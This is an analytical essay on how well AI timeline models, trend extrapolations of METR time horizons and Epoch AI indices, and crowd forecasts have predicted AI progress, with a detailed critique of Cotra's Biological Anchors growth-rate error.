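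Modellers can get around this shortage by borrowing from other fields. Farmer and Lafond could not use a single series of 15 or 20 points to estimate how shocks persist, so they used one value for all their technologies. The same approach could show how wrong an AI trend is likely to be. But it assumes that AI is similar to transistors and solar panels, and people who expect AI to speed up its own development deny this. The record of computing is ambiguous. Costs have fallen roughly exponentially for decades while engineers used computers to design better computers, but Farmer and Lafond mention studies of longer periods that found faster than exponential improvement.

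**Detailed models have beaten simple ones where the mechanism was known and stable.** The laws of physics will be the same next year, and shoppers' habits will probably be similar next month, but a profitable trading pattern may disappear. In AI timeline models, some equations describe better-known and more stable mechanisms than others. Researchers have measured how capability rises with training computation on many systems, although the relationship can shift when developers change their methods, as it did with reasoning models in 2024. Nobody has comparable data on how much faster research goes when AI does most of it. Economists have studied diminishing returns to research in many industries, which gives modellers a reasonable form for the equation, but a guessed parameter can still produce a very wrong date.

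**Inputs that are easier to forecast than the outcome.** Walmart schedules promotions in advance, so using them as an input adds almost no error, and V is close to zero. Using Wright's law helps less in practice because the forecaster has to predict production. For AI, computing power probably meets the condition over the next two or three years. By the 2040s, it will depend on investors' confidence, politics and the profits from AI itself. Forecasters who can't predict how capable AI will be in 2040 have little hope of predicting those profits.

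The shortage of good inputs is a reason to use computing power for short-range forecasts and to be wary of it at longer range. It doesn't justify ignoring computing power, because a trend fit also depends on its continued growth. Way and colleagues preferred Wright's law to Moore's law for a similar reason, although the two are about equally accurate. Wright's law lets costs respond to how much people build, and a government choosing an energy policy wants to know how building more would change costs.

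**A foreseeable change that a trend would miss** makes T large. Weather models are most useful when a storm is approaching, and including promotions improves a sales forecast because they interrupt the usual pattern. In both cases the forecaster knows roughly when the change will happen. The energy modellers were also right that solar costs can't fall at the same rate forever, but they put the end of the trend far too early. According to Way and colleagues, improving technologies often spend many decades in their exponential phase. Forecasters usually estimate the end of such a phase by fitting an S-shaped curve, and Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard fitting methods.

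This condition is the most disputed for AI. Detailed models include two expected departures from the trend, a slowdown from limits on money, chips and energy, and a speedup from the automation of research. If both are real, a forecaster needs to know how large each is and which comes first. A forecaster who includes only the slowdown, or gets the order wrong, could do worse than one who simply extends the trend. The modellers are right that a steady trend to 2045 is a strong assumption, but forecasts of solar power show that guessing when the trend will change can be worse.

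**Frequent correction.** Weather forecasters rarely have to rely on a calculation more than a few days old. Google DeepMind's latest global weather model, *WeatherNext 3*, produces a new forecast every hour. New measurements stop small errors from building up, and developers can tell from daily scores which changes improve a model.

Correcting forecasts doesn't help much if there is no lasting pattern to learn. In the M6 competition, all five winners of the forecasting prize updated their forecasts in every round, but across all teams, those that submitted more often did hardly any better. COVID-19 modellers received new data every week, and a third of their models still did worse than a simple baseline.

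AI modellers revise their forecasts every few months with newer inputs, but moving a median for AGI from 2032 to 2030 doesn't show whether 2030 is more accurate. A model that also forecasts next year's time horizons or computing power can be scored on those forecasts, and its developers can drop the parts that add error. The scores would be a fair test of the model's short-range equations, but a much weaker test of its equations for automated research, whose effects mostly come later.

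## What went wrong in the Biological Anchors forecast?

In 2020, the median date for transformative AI in Cotra's model was in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040, and by early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, people were debating dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The original date could still be right, since AGI hasn't arrived. But we can already check several of the model's inputs, and its forecast of growth in effective compute was far too low.

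### The error in the growth rate

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against newer figures from Epoch AI, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their main error was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to grow 1.3-fold a year, when it grew about threefold. They also made a smaller error by leaving out changes in the length of training runs. They came close on spending and the price of computing, even though the boom in data centres had barely begun when Cotra wrote.

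Raising the annual growth of effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold moves the estimated date of AGI from about 2042 to about 2032. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀ g years. Counting from 2020, that is 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth.

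Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.3 for algorithmic progress leaves about 2.8-fold growth in physical computing power. Epoch AI's figure for physical computing power alone is also 3.6-fold, by coincidence. We can correct the two inputs separately.

| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
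|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Computing power only | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting the algorithms removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years of error.

The uncorrected calculation gives 2042 rather than the 2050s because it leaves out the slowdown in growth that Cotra expected. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 amount to about 2.5-fold growth a year, and at that pace twelve orders of magnitude take 31 years. We can't judge from data from 2020 to 2025 whether she was wrong about the 2030s. Growth in spending may still slow as she expected, but it would do so from a much higher level of effective compute.

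### One study of image classifiers

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The computation required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra also considered a 2013 review of six other areas of computing, which a colleague summarised as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

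Cotra then slowed the trend to a halving every two to three years. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark, so researchers can work directly on improving their scores. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any reduction in the compute needed to train one would have to come from improvements made for other purposes. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to adjust the trend in the opposite direction.

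Those readers would have been closer. If she had used the 1.7-fold figure unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18.0 years instead of 21.6. If she had sped the trend up by as much as she slowed it down, they would have taken 15.4 years. So her adjustment explains about a third of the error. Most of the rest comes from the study, which measured progress at matching AlexNet after that had become an easy task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones.

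A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less innocent explanation, though one involving ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit. Social pressure may have more or less settled the answer in advance, so that if the figure for algorithms had been higher, Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

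Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that Cotra had little choice. He said that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind, that the other inputs were roughly right, and that even rounding the figure up would have given a date far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020. This is a good answer, and rounding up would have removed more than half of the error in the calculation above. But it doesn't explain why Cotra made the choices she did. Her revision also came before the release of ChatGPT, when opinion shifted most.

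### Why the growth rate matters so much

Suppose the gap G is 12 ± 2 orders of magnitude and the growth rate r is 1.0 ± 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, where the ranges are standard deviations and the two errors are independent. The time to AGI is T = G / r, and for small errors its variance is approximately

(σ_G / r)² + (G × σ_r / r²)² = 2² + 3.6² = 17,

where σ_G and σ_r are the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the date is therefore about 4.1 years, and the growth rate accounts for 76% of the variance. Learning the exact gap would reduce the uncertainty only to 3.6 years, while learning the exact rate would reduce it to 2. An error in the rate matters more because it repeats every year, as it did in Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs. It also has lopsided effects. A rate of 1.3 brings the date forward by 2.8 years, but a rate of 0.7 delays it by 5.1.

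The blogger nostalgebraist had criticised the model along these lines. He mainly complained that it amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since exponential growth eventually reaches any requirement. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that given this one, the model was still useful for calculating a date. That seems right. But nostalgebraist also argued more broadly that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and he noticed that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. He complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Alexander concedes that this aside turned out to matter more than the main argument.

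Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving time of computing prices and for algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had put her uncertainty into the gap instead. Excluding the 10% of her weight on "more than any of these", the medians of her anchors have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. At a rate of 1.0 order of magnitude a year, this adds 3.5 years of uncertainty to the date, almost exactly as much as an uncertainty of 0.3 in the rate would. By leaving out uncertainty in the rate, Cotra omitted about half of the variance. That uncertainty would matter more than uncertainty in the gap only for someone who trusts the comparison with the brain more than she did.

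Alexander thinks that a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each input affects the result, would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial if Cotra had given it a range. It would also have raised the model's low probability for early dates. It would have done little to correct the median, because the range would still have been centred on 1.3-fold growth, which was too low. Hobbhahn did predict faster algorithmic progress, but he had two more years of data than Cotra.

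### Did a new paradigm spoil the calculation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors, and he expected a change in how people build AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 however much they spent, but which were common by 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He therefore expected AGI before Cotra's date whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly.

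Alexander replied that no such change had happened by 2026. The one obvious break since 2020 was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which he thinks was too small to explain the error. But he accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

But recent data suggest that the change was larger than he allows. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite a better pretraining result. The companies use different data and test settings, so the comparison is rough.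 Still, much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Cotra's model could represent this only as faster algorithmic progress.

Even the apparently steady progress of earlier years may have come from a few inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* emphasises the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018. It made a large difference, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that innovations of this kind account for 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstructed for 2023-sized training runs, measured on a logarithmic scale. So Yudkowsky was right that single inventions matter a great deal. These inventions made Cotra's rate too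 low, but they didn't make her calculation meaningless, because forecasters have so far been able to count them as extra effective compute.

### The corrected rate is uncertain too

The figure of 3 that replaces 1.3 is itself uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. But the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

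The central estimate by Ho and colleagues of sixfold progress a year shows the problem. It rests on three generations of Meta's Llama models that imply very different rates, with fivefold progress a year for the first generation, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms of their time, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

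MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold per year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least computation anyone has used to reach a capability level, and it includes improvements made after pretraining. Some of the savings come from training small models on the outputs of better ones, which helps companies catch up but may do little to advance the frontier. One commenter thought the estimate was too high for several reasons, but agreed that threefold was too low.

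If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year, closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 9.0 years. Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress runs from none to fiftyfold a year, which gives 21.6 and 5.3 years respectively. Counting from 2020, the gap would close between 2025 and 2042. Since 2025 passed without AGI, either algorithmic progress was slower than fiftyfold a year for at least part of that period, or the gap is larger than twelve orders of magnitude.

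Algorithmic progress may also have no single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a new technique makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Measuring progress on the larger run would give a much higher figure. Gundlach and colleagues add that such gains require continued growth in computing power. If so, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress, but Cotra forecast the two separately.

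Estimates of computing power are also less reliable than they seemed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. In response, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov halved his estimate of the computing power behind some of these models, from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000 (comment on *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

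GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, so growth of 3.6-fold a year would give about 2 × 10²⁶ by 2026. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations implies growth of at most 3.2-fold a year. If that model is as capable as 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute would make it, algorithms must have improved at least 3.4-fold a year. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan credits this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. But Anthropic may not be typical. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

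The share of growth that comes from algorithms matters even if the total is right. Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth in total and 1.3-fold from algorithms. At those rates, a treaty that froze the size of training runs would make the remaining progress take about 4.9 times as long. On Epoch AI's numbers it would take 2.2 times as long, and less than that if algorithms contribute more than Epoch AI estimated. The delay would be longer if algorithmic gains depend on runs getting larger.

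### A bad input or a bad method?

Alexander argues that the method was sound, because correcting the figure for algorithms would have made the forecast nearly right. Complexity didn't cause the mistake, because a forecaster who simply divided the gap by the growth rate would have made the same one if she had used the same study. Because Cotra forecast spending, prices and algorithms separately, Crox could see which forecast had failed.

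But the detail didn't prevent the mistake either, and it may have distracted from it. Cotra worked much harder on the requirement for AGI than on algorithmic progress, yet the simple division above shows that the growth rate deserved at least as much attention. Her adjustment of the measured trend resembles that of energy modellers, who used their judgement to forecast a slower decline in solar costs than the trend implied. In both cases the unadjusted trend would have been more accurate, though two cases are too few to show that forecasters should never adjust a trend.

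Correcting the forecast was also harder than it looks in hindsight. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox needed a further change to get there. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the effective compute that AGI requires from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, because he judged that AI in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admitted was hard to ground in data. The two changes together gave late 2028, and 2030 is the mean of his scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035. That date matches current opinion, but the match does not test the model, because opinion could be wrong and a modeller can keep correcting inputs until the answer looks plausible.

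The estimated gap could be wrong too. If Cotra's shortest anchor, which has a 30-second horizon and requires 10³¹ operations, were right, the gap from 2020 would be only eight orders of magnitude, which would take less than eight years to close at the corrected rate. Alexander thinks this anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, and a model that learns from one word at a time can go on to do much longer tasks.

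Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays another doubt, from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how much less efficient the AI of 2020 was than the brain by using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the right answer changes by nearly five orders of magnitude in a decade. At the corrected growth rate, starting from the wrong decade would shift the forecast date by more than four years, and nobody can check the starting point until someone builds AGI.

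## How well have trend lines predicted AI progress?

Cotra would have made a better forecast if she had extended a measured trend without adjusting it. We can already score some forecasts that simply extend trends in AI's abilities, because METR and Epoch AI keep adding new models to their series. The scores depend heavily on which years the forecaster fits the trend to. A line fitted to METR's 2024 results has predicted the results since March 2025 well, while a line fitted to all the results since 2019 has been much too low.

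### From test scores to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's method by testing AI models on 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. METR timed skilled people on more than 800 attempts and used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. The researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable times. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

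For each AI, METR fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is four or five times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

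Kwa and colleagues then plotted log h against each model's release date and drew a straight line through the points. The slope means h doubled every 212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days.

They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that AI finds easy, every horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the slope would barely change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* after allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, an untested possibility that could change the slope as well.

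As in Cotra's model, the forecast dates depend more on the growth rate than on the starting level. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI will reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours. Halving today's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

### Which years should the line use?

Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days, half the long-run figure. They trusted this estimate much less than the long-run one because it was based on only about six models.

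In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its series, with 228 tasks. The table gives the doubling time in days for each starting year. The version 1.0 figures include models that came out after the original paper.

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from the change in tasks. With the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, all of which made the trend line steeper. The top row hardly changes because METR kept the old figures for its earliest models. METR also increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it has timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

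Even a straight-line extrapolation requires choosing which period of data to fit, and the choice matters a great deal. Starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 7 hours by November 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives 32. The horizon reaches one month in mid-2029 at the slower pace and in August 2027 at the faster one. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% range of late 2028 to early 2031 for that milestone, which allows for noise in the data but not for a change in the trend. Under their faster trend, half the probability falls in 2027 and early 2028, before that range begins.

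Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index also sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. At the original conversion of about five points per doubling of METR's time horizon, those rates correspond to a doubling every seven and a half months before the change and every four months after it. Epoch AI also found that progress in METR's own series sped up by 40% in October 2024.

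A later fit by Epoch AI splits the same index by type of model instead of by date. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The two fits suggest different causes. If progress sped up in April 2024, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because none had been released yet.

### Scoring the two lines

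We can test the slopes that METR published in March 2025 against its later measurements. Each forecast below starts from one hour in March 2025 and runs to the month when METR first published a figure for that model. All figures are 50% horizons in hours. The measured values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are the revised ones from version 1.1.

| Model and date | 212-day doubling | 104-day doubling | Measured, with 95% range |
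|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12 (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 4.0 | 17 | at least 16 (8.5–55) |

For all four models, the 212-day line falls below the measured range and the 104-day line falls inside it. The 104-day line did well for a slope that its own authors hardly trusted, but its results count for less than four separate successes because METR tested the models on largely the same tasks. The steepest available line is also not always the best. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about 70 days on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and suspected that poor estimates of the human times had made it too short. That slope would have given 68 hours by May 2026, above the top of the range.

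In 2025 it was hard to tell which line was right. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, about midway between the two forecasts. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Its figure for 2024 is well above METR's 104 days, so analysts could disagree about the slope even for the same year.

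Many forecasters therefore predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. Todd writes that his early forecasts were often halfway between the two, and that they were too slow because the new trend continued. Most people on the forecasting panel he joined expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured that in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track. The AI Futures Project's median doubling time was 5.5 months, exactly halfway between seven and four. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

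A forecast halfway between the two lines in the table was a reasonable hedge. The lines were about two doublings apart by May 2026, so if either line was right, the midpoint would be off by about one doubling, while choosing a single line risked being off by two. The midpoint is 8.3 hours, just below METR's range.

Some forecasters stayed near the old trend even later. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and she added some in case progress had sped up. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Her median was close to the lowest of the three estimates that the doubling times in version 1.1 give for the end of 2026, which are about 22, 44 and 120 hours when counted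 from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

It is getting harder to say which of these is right. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), so the figure for Mythos Preview is at the limit of what the tasks can measure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

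### Straight lines and curves

The other choice is whether the line on the logarithmic scale should be straight or bend upwards. Kwa and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect an upward bend. An AGI that could do every task that human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system arrived. We can't tell from this when the bend would begin, and they also expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat.

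The most useful published test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance. The four series were Epoch AI's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML.

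On the first three, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, and progress showed no sign of speeding up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

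Two lines take four parameters instead of two, and in this test the extra parameters were worth adding. This may be because the forecaster only has to know which models reason before they answer, and doesn't have to find the break in a noisy series. But nobody could have drawn the second line at the start of 2024, and a forecaster in late 2024 would have had only a few points to fit it to. Epoch AI came up with this split after the change had happened, so the test is stronger evidence that the split works than that anyone would have chosen it in time.

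Several upward-bending curves came close to the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the rate of growth. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes 89 days. If every doubling takes 89 days, the first three take 267 days. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three take 241 days, a difference too small to detect with error bars as wide as METR's. But the steady trend takes about two and a half years to reach a horizon of ten working years, and the accelerating trend reaches infinity before then.

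The faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon in *AI 2027* has had an early test. A commenter in the thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, read it as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August 2025, and METR measured three hours in April 2026, so the curve was at least about four months too early. Forecasters who expected three hours at the end of 2026 were eight months too late.

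Neither group ran this kind of test on an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI didn't include one among the eight it tested, and METR rejected using one because it had seen no slowdown. An S-curve would almost certainly have done worse than the alternatives over this period, because it bends downwards on a logarithmic scale while the data bent upwards. But that result wouldn't be evidence about what happens once money or chips run short.

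The vertical axis can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in version 1.1, and its successors passed through this easier range around 2024, so some of that year's apparent speed-up may come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because progress was also fast beyond that range. The horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

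### Predicting the series and predicting real work

A trend line can predict METR's measurements accurately and still mislead people about what AI can do in an ordinary job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this has happened. Naam converted the capability scores of models that OpenAI and Google use internally into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, these inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one he draws from OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, he infers an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

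Naam's larger ratios depend on a conversion that may be too generous. METR's measured 80% horizon reached three hours in April. Even if it then doubled every 89 days, it would have been about nine hours by September. The gap with OpenAI would still be large, but about 44-fold instead of 133-fold.

The OpenAI figures come from its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and the Google figures come from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete without human help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. An average over such different kinds of work depends a lot on how much of each kind it includes.

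The 46% also suggests that the agents' 50% horizon is at least about two hours, which is at least ten times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. In METR's tests, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon. So Naam's gap would be at most about half as large if measured at 50% success.

Tasks that nobody could complete might explain part of this. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two, and then 15% of its tasks turn out to be impossible whatever their length, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the AI has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks. METR's formula then gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the AI would have no 80% horizon at all. In an addendum, Naam replies to this objection and to two others,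 that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong starting point and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. He uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

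Familiarity with the work probably matters too. METR tested AI models on five real problems from its own code, which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix as the staff who maintained the code. The models did about as well as their horizons predicted when Kwa and colleagues measured task length by the contractors' times, but worse when they used the staff's. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would need, familiarity could account for anywhere from a small part to most of a 33-fold gap.

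Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. In METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations, and staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. Yet in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with Naam's 12-minute horizon, because OpenAI described what the system can do on suitable tasks, while Naam measured what it does reliably on the work people give it.

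For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach any horizon on real work about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark, and a forecaster could add that delay. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay gets longer every year, and the benchmark trend will give dates that are increasingly too early.

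Four months is a short time to detect this, since even the fast trend predicts only about one doubling. OpenAI also says that its researchers now give agents more complex tasks, which could hold down the success rate as the agents improve. METR's earlier evidence favoured a constant gap. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others. AI did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks of under an hour its success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. However, the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nobody has yet published several years of data on work like that, so forecasters have to guess how its trend compares with METR's when they estimate when research will be automated.

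## How well has pooled judgement predicted AI progress?

People can allow for things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a company's plans or a new way of training models, so a crowd's forecast might be better than a trend line at predicting whether recent progress will last. But most crowds have expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, though one survey's forecasts for a year ahead were close. Crowds have erred in both directions on AI's wider effects.

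### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

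| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. Better language models improved all four results, so the four misses were not independent. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000. If the outcomes always came together, it would be 2.3%. The same calculations for the experts give one in 500 and 8.6%. The superforecasters very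 probably underestimated progress, but the experts may only have been unlucky.

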